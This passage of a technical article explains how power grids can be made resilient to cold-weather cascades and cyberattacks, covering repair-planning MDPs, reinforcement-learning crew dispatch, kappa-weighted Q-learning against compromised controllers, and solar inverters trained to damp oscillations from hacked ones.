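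The cuts in Texas lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 MW. Operators of two neighbouring grids also cut off customers, and the combined 23,418 MW was the largest controlled cut in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died during the freeze, most of them from causes connected with the outages.

### One cold front, three kinds of damage

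The cold reduced the supply of both electricity and gas and increased the demand for both. Models that treat these as independent risks would give the combination an extremely low probability, by the same arithmetic as for the shared password in Poland. A simulator for training a policy can avoid that error by sampling the weather first, then making failures, fuel supply and demand depend on it.

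At the plants, the cold often made control systems act on false readings. Many plants measure pressure or water level through a thin pipe of standing water, and the reading is wrong when that water freezes. One Texas coal unit shut down while producing 577 MW because a frozen instrument wrongly showed too much water in its steam drum. The effect was similar to that of an attacker sending the control system a false measurement.

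Gas production in Texas fell by 70.1% from its January average. FERC and NERC attribute 25.3% of the decline in the region's gas production to freezing, 18% to owners closing wells to prevent it, and 21.5% to power cuts. ERCOT ordered some of those power cuts. Most of the gas facilities the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of customers to protect, so an order that saved the grid from immediate collapse could also cut off fuel to its power plants.

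As an invented example, suppose that ERCOT cuts 1,000 MW of demand, and 10 MW of that was running gas wells and compressors. If each of those megawatts kept 30 MW of power plants supplied, the order eventually removes 300 MW of generation and relieves the grid by only 700 MW. If gas facilities made up more than one-thirtieth of the cut, the order would remove more generation than demand. The true size of this effect is unknown because fallen power lines also shut down gas facilities during the storm, but it was probably not the main cause of the gas shortage. Power cuts already accounted for 18% of the production decline on 14 February, a figure that includes only part of ERCOT's cuts.

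A policy that decides which customers to cut off must therefore account for what those customers supply. It must also give enough weight to later effects, because cutting off a compressor relieves the grid at once but reduces its fuel supply later. With a discount factor close to 0, a learning program would give little weight to the lost fuel.

Backup is most useful when it doesn't share the cause of the failure. In 2021, how much help a grid could get from outside depended on where the cold reached. ERCOT could import only a little over 1,000 MW from other grids. MISO, which runs a neighbouring grid, at one point received nearly 13,000 MW from areas to the east with milder weather.

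Texas had plenty of warning, whereas Poland had no earlier attack of the same kind to learn from. The 2021 freeze was the fourth time in ten years that cold weather had endangered the region's grid, and parts of Texas had been colder in 1983. After a similar event in 2011, federal investigators had recommended preparing plants for winter, yet 26 units in ERCOT still had no plan for it. In 2021, 81% of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures the units were specified to withstand. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting instruments and wind turbine blades from ice would have reduced the freeze-related losses in ERCOT by 67%. A better control policy would have helped during the freeze, but probably less than insulation.

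### Computing a policy for failures that spread

After a disaster, somebody has to decide what to repair first while failures are still spreading between networks. *Distributed and Optimal Resilient Planning of Large-Scale Interdependent Critical Infrastructures* (Huang, Chen and Zhu, 2018) models this choice as a Markov decision process. Each component, such as a generator or a subway station, is a node in a network, and a link from one node to another means the first affects the second. The state x lists which nodes work (xᵢ = 1) and which have failed (xᵢ = 0). The action a lists which nodes to repair or maintain (aᵢ = 1) and which to leave alone (aᵢ = 0). A node's chance of working at the next step depends on its own state, the states of the nodes that affect it and its action aᵢ.

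The reward counts the benefit from working nodes minus the cost of repairs. The value V(x) of a state is the highest expected return obtainable from it, and it satisfies

V(x) = max [ R(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions a and the sum over all next states x′. This is the Bellman equation, and solving it gives the best policy. The difficulty is size. Twenty nodes have 2²⁰ states, about a million, and as many possible joint actions, which makes about a trillion pairs.

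Huang and colleagues first replace the value function with a much simpler one:

V(x) ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each working node adds a fixed weight wᵢ, and a failed node adds nothing. This leaves 20 unknown numbers instead of a million. The method finds them with linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Here the constraints require V(x) to be at least as large as the bracket in the Bellman equation for every state and action.

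That still leaves a trillion constraints, but sparse links make them easier to handle. All the constraints hold if the worst one does. Because each node depends on only a few others, the expression for the worst constraint is a sum of small terms, each involving a few nodes. The program can then deal with the nodes one at a time. For each node, it finds the best choice for every combination of values of the nodes that share a term with it, stores the results in a small table and removes the node. If every node affected every other, these tables would be as large as the original problem.

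Sparse links also make the finished policy easy to run. If repairing one node does not directly change another's chance of failing at the next step, and if rewards and costs add up node by node, each node can choose its own action by maximising

γ wᵢ P(node i works at the next step) − cost of the action

Huang and colleagues prove that these separate choices yield the same reward as a central search that uses the same approximate values. If each node's future depends on its own state and those of three others, there are only 20 × 2⁴ = 320 local situations to consider.

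The result is a simple rule if one also assumes that repairs always succeed and that failed nodes stay down until repaired. If the discount factor is left out, as in the paper, a failed node is worth repairing if the repair costs less than the node's weight, and a working node is worth maintaining if maintenance costs less than its weight times its probability of failing. Suppose a node has a weight of 25, maintenance costs 1, and the node fails with probability 0.01 when its neighbours work and 0.2 when one is down. Maintenance is worth 0.25 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the node should be maintained only after a neighbour fails. A node with a weight of 2.5 would not be maintained in either case, because the benefit is at most 0.5.

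### Power and subway in New York

The test case comes from Hurricane Sandy, which flooded New York in October 2012. A power cut stopped the pumps that should have drained the subway, and the closed subway made it harder for repair crews to reach damaged electrical equipment. Huang and colleagues modelled ten subway stations in lower Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn, each with a local backup generator, as 20 nodes. They based the reward for each location on passenger numbers. The World Trade Center station and its generator received the highest weight, 25.2, and Fulton Street the lowest, 2.6.

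Once the program had the weights, the central search took 13,843.7 seconds, nearly four hours, to find the policy. Making the choices separately took 2.1 seconds and produced the same policy. Much like in the example above, the World Trade Center generator received maintenance while it still worked if the neighbouring one at Chambers Street had failed.

Simulations that began with every node working gave these returns:

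| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Computed policy | 985.44 |
| Repair every failed node, leave the others alone | 979.81 |
| Repair failed nodes with probability 4/5, maintain working ones with probability 1/5 | 947.17 |
| Do nothing | 796.87 |

With no repairs, the number of working nodes soon fell to zero, even though the initial failure probability was only 0.01. Repairing whatever was broken achieved 97% of the computed policy's gain over doing nothing. The computed policy's return was only 0.6% higher than that of this simple rule.

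The advantage might be larger where crews are scarce, because then the order of repairs matters more. But the method is also harder to use there, because a limit on the total number of repairs means the nodes can no longer choose separately. Huang and colleagues can add such a limit to the linear program, but they leave studying resource constraints to future work.

The model also assumes that, given the present state, each node fails or survives independently at the next step. Failures can therefore spread along links, but no single shock can hit many nodes at once. A designer could add a weather node that affects all the others, which would only double the number of local situations. The model also leaves out part of Sandy's vicious circle, because the state of the subway affects the reward at the power nodes but not how quickly crews can repair them.

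Above all, this policy is computed from a known model rather than learned from experience. Someone has to supply the probability that each failure causes another, and the quality of the policy depends on how accurate those probabilities are. A model of the Spanish grid built from the official rules before April 2025 would have had the wrong settings for many relays.

### Learning where to send repair crews

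A repair plan also depends on knowing what is broken. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) notes that methods for optimising repair schedules usually assume complete information about the damage and the possible actions. After a storm, however, crews often discover the damage as they go. A program can instead use reinforcement learning to train on many simulated storms and learn how to respond to incomplete reports.

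Amani (2026), in *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration*, trained such a policy to assign repair crews after hurricanes and floods. Its inputs are the known condition of each component, travel and repair times, the available crews and how much each repair would help restore supply. It was trained by actor-critic learning, in which one part of the program, the actor, chooses assignments and another, the critic, estimates the return that will follow. The actor learns from comparing results with the critic's estimates, which shows which choices turned out better than expected. The policy chooses again when a new field report arrives.

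A filter called a feasibility mask removes from the policy's options any assignment that would overload lines, break the rules for switching equipment or exceed the crews' working time. These are hard limits, but the mask could still approve a dangerous repair if the records of the network were wrong.

Amani tested the policy in simulated storms on two standard test networks, with 13 and 123 nodes. Compared with both simple rules and mixed-integer programming, the policy reduced the energy that customers went without, the time to restore critical customers and the distance crews travelled. Mixed-integer programming searches for the best plan among choices that cannot be split, such as whether a crew goes to one site or another.

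The comparison was about decisions made in real time. Given complete information and enough time, a mixed-integer program finds the best plan for its model, which a learned policy can at most match. But the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of repairs. A single crew can make 12 repairs in about 479 million orders, and a new report may change which order is best. Most of the computation for a learned policy happens during training, so it can produce a decision almost immediately.

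It still relies on simulated storms resembling real ones, and 123 nodes is small for a city's network. It also depends on field reports arriving. Power Magazine reported that during the Iberian restoration, voice communication failed at regional grid operators and power plants, and several attempts to restart local areas on their own collapsed. Training a dispatcher for such conditions would need to include reports that arrive late or not at all.

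## A learning rule that allows for loss of control

Klima and colleagues prepare controllers for attacks by changing the learning rule, without having to simulate any. They introduced their rule in two papers in 2018 and extended it in 2019. It calculates the value of each state as though an attacker will be in control there with probability κ.

### Averaging over who is in control

Q-learning moves each entry of its table towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′), the value of the next state, is normally the highest Q-value available there. For a single controller, Klima and colleagues replace it with a weighted average:

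V(s′) = (1 − κ) max Q(s′, a) + κ min Q(s′, a)

Under this learning rule, an attacker is in control with probability κ and takes the worst action. Otherwise, the controller takes its best action. When κ = 0, the rule is plain Q-learning.

Suppose the three actions in the next square have Q-values of −3, −6 and −100, the last because it leads into a puddle. Plain Q-learning values the square at −3. With κ = 0.1, the new rule values it at 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−100) = −12.7. Suppose the robot then makes an ordinary move into this square and loses 1 point, and the table holds −4 for that move. Plain Q-learning leaves the entry at −4. The new rule moves it towards −13.7 even though there was no attack, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it drops to −4.97.

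The −100 comes from the controllers' own random moves during training. Plain Q-learning leaves that entry out when it calculates the square's value, but the new rule uses it as an estimate of what an attacker could do.

This means the controllers have to try the harmful actions themselves. They soon do on a small board, but no grid operator would allow it on a live network, so for a power grid this has to happen in a simulator. The model also limits an attacker to the controller's own actions, so it covers opening a circuit breaker at the wrong moment but not sending a false measurement to another controller.

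Other kinds of failure need only a different average. In its general form, the rule is

V(s) = Σ p(σ | s) Σ σ(s, a) Q(s, a)

where the first sum runs over the policies σ (sigma) that might be in control, and the second over the actions a. The probability that σ is in control in state s is p(σ | s), and σ(s, a) is the probability that it then chooses a. A controller that malfunctions at random picks each of the three actions above equally often, for an average of −36.3. The square is then worth −6.3, about half as bad as with an attacker.

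### Two controllers

In the version for two controllers, an attacker can hold only one of them at a time, and each is equally likely to be the target. The formula that Klima and colleagues gave in 2018 is

V(s) = (1 − κ) Q(s, b₁, b₂) + (κ/2) min Q(s, a₁, b₂) + (κ/2) min Q(s, b₁, a₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the planned actions, the pair with the highest Q-value. The first minimum is over controller 1's actions a₁, and the second is over controller 2's actions a₂. An attacker who has taken over controller 1 replaces b₁ with the most harmful action, while controller 2 still takes b₂.

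Suppose the robot can pass close to a puddle or take a detour, with these Q-values:

| Next square | Both healthy | Attacker holds controller 1 | Attacker holds controller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the puddle | −3 | −100 | −6 |
| On the detour | −5 | −7 | −7 |

At κ = 0.1, the values of the two squares are

- near the puddle: 0.9 × (−3) + 0.05 × (−100) + 0.05 × (−6) = −8.0
- on the detour: 0.9 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−7) + 0.05 × (−7) = −5.2

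The detour wins, although it is 2 points worse when nothing goes wrong. For any κ, the square near the puddle is worth −3 − 50κ and the detour −5 − 2κ. These are equal at κ = 1/24, or about 0.042, and above that the controllers choose the detour. (In actual training the Q-values would also change with κ, because they include the risk of losing control later on.)

### Who moves last

The 2019 paper gives a different formula:

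V(s) = (1 − κ) max Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) minₐ₁ maxₐ₂ Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) minₐ₂ maxₐ₁ Q(s, a₁, a₂)

Klima and colleagues remark that the order of min and max reflects an all-knowing attacker who moves last. But in the usual reading of the formula's second term, the attacker chooses a₁ first, and the healthy controller then picks the best a₂ in reply, as if it already knew about the attack.

The difference can be large. Imagine a square with one puddle immediately to the right and another immediately below, but with a safe square on the diagonal. The Q-values might be:

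| | Controller 2 stays | Controller 2 moves down |
|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 stays | −4 | −100 |
| Controller 1 moves right | −100 | −3 |

Suppose an attacker has taken over controller 1. If controller 2 can see what the attacker does, it stays or moves to match, so the worst outcome is −4. If the attacker acts last, it does the opposite of controller 2, and the outcome is −100. The table gives the same two values when the attacker has taken over controller 2. At κ = 0.1, the 2019 formula therefore gives the square a value of −3.1, and the 2018 formula gives it −12.7.

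The 2019 formula suits a team whose healthy members can detect an attack and respond within the same step. Controllers that run on separate hardware and act at the same time can rarely do that, so the 2018 formula fits the problem better. It also agrees with the remark about the attacker.

With a single controller, it makes no difference whether the controller or the attacker chooses first. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proved this for a closely related problem. At each step only one of the two acts, so the value is a sum of two separate terms and neither side's best choice depends on the other's. With two controllers, a healthy action and a hostile one can combine into a joint action, so it matters what each side knows about the other's choice.

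The 2018 formula also has a weakness, because the controllers choose the plan before they account for the risk. Suppose that in the square near the puddle, controller 2 has one alternative to its planned action, which gives −6 if controller 1 does as planned and −8 if it does not. With this cautious plan, the square is worth 0.9 × (−6) + 0.05 × (−8) + 0.05 × (−6) = −6.1, which is better than −8.0. The controllers still choose the plan with the −3, because they look for the highest Q-value, which is calculated as if the present joint action always goes through. Calculating the whole average for each joint action first, and then choosing the best, would avoid this.

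### Why the values settle

The learning rule's estimates settle because each update shrinks the difference between any two tables. If two tables differ by at most 10 points in any entry, their maxima in a given state differ by at most 10, and so do their minima. A weighted average of the maximum and the minimum therefore also differs by at most 10. The update multiplies this difference by γ, so with γ = 0.9 it falls to at most 9, then 8.1, and after 44 rounds it is below 0.1. Since this holds for any two tables, they all approach the same one.

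In practice, learning corrects one entry at a time from noisy samples. The noise averages out under the same conditions as in plain Q-learning. Klima and colleagues used this to prove that their rule converges for any fixed κ, with one controller or two. They also proved that the one-controller values approach those of plain Q-learning if κ shrinks to zero.

The two-controller proof covers the 2019 formula, with its nested minima and maxima, but not the 2018 one. When two joint actions have almost equal Q-values, a tiny correction can change which of them is the plan, and therefore how much harm an attacker can do. The value of the state may then jump by far more than the correction, so the first step of the proof fails. Averaging before choosing the plan would also fix this, because the maximum of several averages can't change by more than the largest correction to a Q-value.

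The experiments used γ = 1, where the argument no longer guarantees that the disagreement shrinks. Learning can still converge when tasks always end, but that needs a separate proof. In practice, the modified rule gave the same results at different learning rates.

### Puddles and cliffs

Klima and colleagues compared their rule with Q-learning and two related methods, SARSA and Expected SARSA. SARSA updates an entry using the Q-value of the next action the controller actually takes, even if that action is random. Expected SARSA uses the average Q-value over the actions the controller might take. Both methods therefore learn the value of a policy that acts at random one time in ten, which already makes them cautious near puddles and so harder to beat than Q-learning. Klima and colleagues also added κ to Expected SARSA by replacing the maximum in their rule with Expected SARSA's average.

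The first test used the ten-by-ten board. Klima and colleagues trained the controllers for 50,000 episodes, tested them for another 50,000 with attacks, and repeated this 100 times. The other two papers use a six-by-six board on which the robot can also turn back. One controller moves it up or down, and the other moves it left, right or two squares to the right. The learned paths had these lengths:

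| κ | Ten-by-ten board | Six-by-six board |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Q-learning) | 10 | 6 |
| 0.001 | not reported | 6 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 16 | not reported |

These lengths appear to count squares, including the first, so a length of 10 means nine moves. On the larger board, κ = 0.01 therefore adds three moves, which lose three points. The penalty for ending in a puddle is 1,000, so the longer path makes up for those points if it cuts the chance of ending in one by about 0.3 percentage points.

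A safer path isn't always longer. On the smaller board, Klima and colleagues found that the modified rule at low κ produced a route as short as the Q-learning route but further from the puddles. Nothing in plain Q-learning favors that route, since both yield the same total reward when nothing goes wrong. The path lengths were also the same in 2019, when the penalty for a puddle was 100 instead of 1,000.

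When κ matched the true probability of attack, modified Q-learning had the best average return on the ten-by-ten board, across attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.9. At 0.001 it stepped into puddles more often than some of the other methods, but its return was still higher because it did not take long detours to avoid a very rare event. A designer who regards a puddle as a hard limit would not accept more steps into puddles for a higher return.

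In 2019, Klima and colleagues trained the controllers on the smaller board for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then tested them for 50,000 episodes with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2. Modified Q-learning again did best throughout. The researchers also trained controllers with attacks or random actions in 10% of steps. The κ methods led most clearly in the first 100 episodes. After 100,000 episodes, they still beat Q-learning and SARSA, but Expected SARSA sometimes matched them.

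The same paper tested one controller on the cliff walk, a standard exercise in which a robot must cross a board of four rows and twelve columns. A cliff fills the bottom row between the start and the goal. The robot loses 1 point for each move and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while routes one and two rows further up take 15 and 17. With an attack probability of 0.1, a robot on the edge passes all ten exposed squares without an attack only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

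The κ methods did well here, but SARSA and Expected SARSA matched them in places. Klima and colleagues explain that the board has few safe routes that lose little reward, so any cautious learner tends to find the same ones. This suggests that κ helps most where many routes differ in risk and reward.

On the smaller board, Klima and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to distributed control, training two controllers that could not communicate. Each learned its own table and predicted its partner's action from what the partner had done most often. Modified Q-learning still beat plain Q-learning by a wide margin. But in this version each controller allows only for an attack on itself, so it does not learn to position the robot for when its partner turns hostile.

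When the controllers can communicate, they share one table with an entry for every joint action in each state. The table is small for two controllers with a few actions each, but thirty controllers with two actions each have 2³⁰ joint actions, about a billion, in every state. Klima and colleagues call the extension to more controllers relatively straightforward. The formula is, but a system of this size would need some approximation, such as a neural network, and they did not test one.

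### Choosing κ

The designer has to supply κ. Klima and colleagues defend this by treating κ as a target for how much loss of control the policy should withstand, which the designer sets with help from experts who know what kinds of attack or malfunction to expect.

They also tested the methods when κ differed from the true attack probability. On both boards, Q-learning with κ = 0.01 beat the unmodified methods up to an attack probability of 0.05. With κ = 0.1 on the ten-by-ten board, it was best at attack probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. In the 2019 tests, κ stayed at 0.1 while the true probability ranged from 0.025 to 0.2, and the κ methods still did better than the others in most cases. An error of up to about a factor of five therefore did little harm, but for a new kind of attack, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

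In the example of the puddle and the detour, overestimating the risk does less harm than underestimating it. If κ is too high, the robot takes an unnecessary detour and loses at most 2 points. If κ is too low, the robot passes the puddle when it shouldn't and loses 48p − 2 points on average, where p is the true probability of attack. At p = 0.3 that is 12.4 points. A designer in doubt should round κ up in such a case, though the conclusion could reverse if the detour lost the robot many points and the puddle only a few.

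Because κ is a probability per step, its value should reflect how often the controller acts. At one action a second, a controller takes 86,400 steps a day, so κ = 0.01 would mean losing control an average of 864 times a day. One loss in ten years corresponds to a κ of about 3 in a billion. The penalty for the puddle in the example would then have to exceed a billion points before the detour was worthwhile. Setting κ to the true frequency of attacks would thus make the rule almost identical to plain Q-learning, unless the penalties were enormous. For fast controllers, it works better to choose κ according to how cautious the policy should be.

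### Attacks that last

Part of the problem is that a real attack lasts longer than one step. In all these experiments, whether the attacker had control at one step did not depend on earlier steps. At κ = 0.1, the chance of the attacker having control for ten steps in a row is therefore 10⁻¹⁰. In the Polish attack, many controllers failed together and some stayed out of service. The two-controller rule excludes both features, because it treats each step independently and gives zero probability to an attack on both controllers in the same step.

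The assumption affects what the controllers learn. On the cliff walk, a robot two rows above the edge falls only if the attacker pushes it down three consecutive times. If each push has an independent probability of 0.1, that happens once in a thousand tries, so two spare rows seem to be enough protection, but an attacker who keeps control for ten steps can easily push the robot over the edge.

Klima and colleagues' answer is a more general model, which they described in 2018. A control function C(s, a, c) → c′ determines who will be in control next, c′, from the present state s, the action a and whoever is in control now, c. The model therefore has a memory. A simple case for one controller has a probability p that an attack begins and a probability q that it continues for another step. The learning program then needs two tables, Qₕ for when the controller is healthy and Q꜀ for when it is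 compromised, and moves their entries towards

- healthy: r + γ [ (1 − p) max Qₕ(s′, a) + p min Q꜀(s′, a) ]
- compromised: r + γ [ (1 − q) max Qₕ(s′, a) + q min Q꜀(s′, a) ]

If p and q both equal κ, the two tables are identical and the rule is the original one. With p = 1/90 and q = 0.9, the attacker is in control 10% of the time in the long run, just as with κ = 0.1. But the chance that the attacker holds the controller for ten given steps in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%, instead of one in ten billion.

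The second table can be learned without more experience. The robot ends up in the same square whoever chose the action, so one observed move can update both tables. Klima and colleagues count such parallel updates as an advantage of supplying the control model separately. In 2019 they mentioned an alternative, which is to record in the state who is in control, but this doubles the number of states. They preferred to keep the probability of attack in the learning rule, because the designer can then choose it and the controllers can prepare before any attack has occurred.

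The 2019 paper does not test the model with memory. It leaves attacks over several steps to future work and suggests treating them as malicious "options". In reinforcement learning, an option is a policy that, once started, runs until some condition ends it. Treating attacks this way seems the right direction for power grids, but the designer would have to estimate how long attacks last as well as how often they begin.

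### Methods that assume more or less of the attacker

The idea of planning against an opponent is older than the κ rule. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended Q-learning to two players with exactly opposite goals. In his method, minimax-Q, the value of a state is

V(s) = max min Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

The maximum runs over the learner's policies π, which may choose actions at random, and the minimum over the opponent's actions o. The sum averages over the learner's actions a. The program uses linear programming to find the best π at every update.

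Randomness helps because the opponent cannot anticipate the learner's action. On the square between two puddles, with an attacker in permanent control of controller 1, any fixed choice by controller 2 leads to −100. If controller 2 moves down with probability of about 0.497 and otherwise stays, the expected result is about −51.8 whatever the attacker does. It could get −4 if it saw the attacker's move first.

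Minimax-Q assumes that the same opponent acts at every step. That fits a board game, but a power grid controller trained this way would plan as if the attack never stopped. Klima and colleagues instead let the attacker act only occasionally, and only through the team's own actions.

Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning, from 2003, already mixed the maximum and the minimum for one controller, with a weight β in place of κ. Klima and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is similar and present their contribution as the more general average, which can also include random failures and several controllers.

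Tessler and colleagues studied almost the same problem for robots that choose forces instead of squares. In their first model, an adversary has a fixed probability of replacing each of the robot's actions, like an occasional shove. In their second, the adversary always contributes a fixed share of the action. With a share of 0.1, a command of 1 and a hostile command of −1 combine to 0.8. This resembles a constant disturbance, such as the robot being heavier than expected. A deterministic policy is enough in the first model, but the best policy in the second may have to be random.

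Tessler and colleagues trained two neural networks, one for the robot and one for the adversary, on simulated machines such as a one-legged hopper. In most tasks, training under either model produced policies that coped better with random disturbances and changes in weight than those from a standard method. The policies also performed better when nothing disturbed them, perhaps because the adversary made the robot explore more. On pole balancing, however, the first model did worse than the standard method. The researchers suggest that the adversary was too strong for the robot to learn the task, or that settings tuned on the hopper did not suit the pole.

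They tried training the robot with the adversary present only in the calculation, never in the robot's actual movements. This preserved most of the benefit in the second model. In the first, which is closer to the κ rule, the improvement appeared only when the adversary also acted during training. A table on a small board records every mistake exactly, but a neural network may poorly estimate what happens after actions it has rarely seen. Preparing for attacks without experiencing them may therefore not work in larger systems.

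Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, proved that the one-controller rule's equation gives the best possible policy against an adversary who takes over with a given probability at each step. They also showed that, for high precision, the number of episodes a learner needs grows as SAH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the permitted shortfall from the best return. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs the same order of experience, so allowing for attacks requires little extra experience in this setting.

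The new algorithm learned faster than Klima and colleagues' method on the cliff walk and pole tasks, with an assumed attack probability of 0.2. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the new algorithm builds a model of the environment and recalculates all its estimates after every episode, while the older one corrects a single entry per move. The new algorithm also carries out simulated attacks during training.

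### Attackers who choose their targets

The κ/2 in the two-controller rule means that the attacker picks either controller with equal probability. A competent attacker would look for the controller whose loss does the most harm. *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries* (Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers, 2021) changes the rule to account for this. For every possible set of K compromised controllers, its method, RoM-Q, calculates the best response of the remaining ones, then uses the value of the worst set. RoM-Q doesn't need a κ, but the designer has to choose K.

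The order of moves is also a problem here, because the paper's formula has the healthy controllers move last, while its algorithm has the attacker move last and lets the healthy controllers randomise, as in minimax-Q. The algorithm's order is more cautious.

They tested RoM-Q on two computers that share a workload. Each can hold three tasks, and a new one arrives at each computer with probability 0.5 per step. The system loses 4 points for completing a task on the first computer, 1 for completing one on the second, 2 for passing a task to the other computer, and 100 for an overflow. Plain Q-learning saved points by leaving both computers nearly full, so an attacker could easily make one of them overflow. RoM-Q cleared tasks more often. It scored slightly lower without attacks, but higher than Q-learning and minimax-Q under all the attacks in the test. The comparison did not include the κ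 rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from allowing for a well-chosen target.

This approach takes a lot of computation because RoM-Q solves a linear program for every possible set of compromised controllers at each update. If five of 30 controllers may be compromised, there are 142,506 such sets. Nisioti and colleagues suggest checking only a sample. In a real grid, an engineer could shorten the list to groups of controllers exposed to a common-cause failure.

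Other researchers train the attackers as well. Phan, Gabor and colleagues divide a team into protagonists, which learn to do the task, and a set proportion of antagonists, which represent failures and learn to obstruct it. The trained antagonists can then be used to test other teams. Mguni and colleagues replace the constant κ with a separate learner, the Switcher, which decides which controller fails and when.

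*Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* allows the attacker to take over any group of controllers up to a given size once the team is in operation, and also covers controllers that do not share a single reward. All these methods require an assumption about what the attacker wants, usually that the team should do as badly as possible. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, relax this assumption by treating the attacker's goal as unknown and planning for a range of goals. For example, an attacker who wants to steal electricity might avoid causing a blackout. The healthy controllers might also have to work out which of their teammates the attacker controls.

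## Training healthy solar inverters to counteract hacked ones

A solar inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. A smart inverter also adjusts its output to the voltage it measures at its own connection, and its manufacturer can remotely change how it does this. In 2015, the manufacturer Enphase and the utility Hawaiian Electric reprogrammed about 800,000 small inverters on Oahu in a single day, as Peisert, Arnold and colleagues recount in *Cybersecurity via Inverter Grid Automatic Reconfiguration (CIGAR) Year 3 Report* (2023). The attackers in Poland mostly silenced equipment, but someone who broke into such an update system could leave the inverters running with harmful settings.

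Their project, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, trained the healthy inverters to counteract such an attack. These inverters respond to the disturbance on the grid without identifying which others are compromised. Roberts, Ngo and colleagues describe the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020), where DER stands for distributed energy resources, such as solar panels and batteries.

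### The two curves that control an inverter

The volt-VAR curve sets how much reactive power the inverter supplies or absorbs at each voltage. When the voltage is low, the inverter supplies reactive power to raise it. Near the nominal voltage it does neither. Above a breakpoint η₃ (eta), it absorbs increasing amounts of reactive power, up to its maximum at η₄. Above η₄, the inverter also follows the volt-watt curve, reducing its active power, the kind that does useful work, until that power reaches zero at η₅.

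Suppose that η₃ is 1.02 and η₄ is 1.06, as fractions of the nominal voltage. Between them, the reactive power is

−q (v − η₃) / (η₄ − η₃)

where v is the voltage, q is the most reactive power the inverter can handle, and a minus sign means absorption. At v = 1.04 this gives −q × 0.02/0.04, so the inverter absorbs half of what it can. Shifting the whole curve up by 0.02 moves the start of absorption to 1.04, and the inverter then absorbs nothing at that voltage. Shifting it down by 0.02 makes the inverter absorb the full amount.

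The formula printed in Roberts and colleagues' paper has η₃ − v in the numerator, with a minus sign in front. At a voltage of 1.04 that gives +q/2, so the inverter would supply reactive power and raise a voltage that is already high. This must be a misprint, because their description and their drawing of the curve both show the inverter absorbing reactive power at that voltage.

The value of q depends on the sunshine. An inverter with capacity s that delivers active power p can handle at most √(s² − p²) of reactive power. In the tests, the inverters' capacity was 10% above the panels' full output. If that output is 1, the limit is √(1.1² − 1²) ≈ 0.46 at full sun and about 0.98 when the panels run at half power. Cutting active power by a tenth at full sun raises the limit to 0.63.

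### How a steep curve makes the voltage swing

An attacker can do harm by making the curve too steep. In an invented example, the voltage would be 1.05 without the inverter, and full absorption lowers it by 0.02. With the curve above, the voltage settles at 1.04, where the inverter absorbs half and lowers it by 0.01. If something pushes the voltage to 1.041, the inverter absorbs slightly more and the voltage goes to 1.0395, then 1.0403, and soon back to 1.04.

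If an attacker narrows the sloping part to the range from 1.035 to 1.045, the inverter still absorbs half at 1.04, but it overreacts to any deviation. Starting at 1.041, the voltage goes to 1.038, 1.044, 1.032 and 1.05, then keeps swinging between 1.03 and 1.05.

Each response multiplies the deviation by the slope of the curve times the inverter's effect on the voltage. The swing dies out only if that product is below 1, and it is 0.5 for the original curve and 2 for the steep one. Peisert and colleagues proved a version of this for many inverters on one feeder, the local network that a substation supplies. The voltages settle when ‖ZC‖ ≤ 1, where Z describes how each inverter's power affects each voltage, C contains the steepest slopes, and the bars measure how much ZC can magnify a disturbance. Steep curves did cause oscillation in the project's simulations, but the proof doesn't show that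 exceeding this limit always does. Real inverters also smooth their response, unlike the one in the example.

Healthy inverters can stop the swings without any change to the compromised ones. This works because, as Arnold, Saha and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adaptive Control of Distributed Energy Resources for Distribution Grid Voltage Stability*, every curve has flat parts, where the inverter's output stays constant when the voltage changes. In the example, healthy inverters nearby could shift their curves down and absorb more. If that lowers the voltage from 1.05 to 1.035, the compromised inverter is on a flat part of its curve, where it absorbs nothing and small voltage changes don't affect its output.

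This works only if enough healthy capacity remains. If the healthy inverters can lower the voltage by only 0.01, it keeps swinging, now between 1.03 and 1.04.

### Learning when to shift the curves

Roberts and colleagues assume that the attacker already has access and can change the breakpoints of some inverters' control curves. In their simulated attacks, the attacker shifts these curves and makes them steeper. The healthy inverters learn a policy for changing their own breakpoints in response.

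Each healthy inverter makes four observations:

- the average strength of the voltage oscillation since its last decision
- the highest such average over a number of recent decisions
- how much reactive power it can handle without giving up active power
- its own previous action

The inverter measures the oscillation by removing the steady part of the voltage, squaring what is left and averaging it. The policy's action shifts both curves by up to 0.05 in either direction, in steps of 0.01. Roberts and colleagues also let the policy change the slopes, but across many training runs it mostly ended up using shifts.

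The reward has four terms, all of them penalties:

R = −(15 × oscillation + 0.05 if the setting changed + 18 × size of the shift + 80 × c²)

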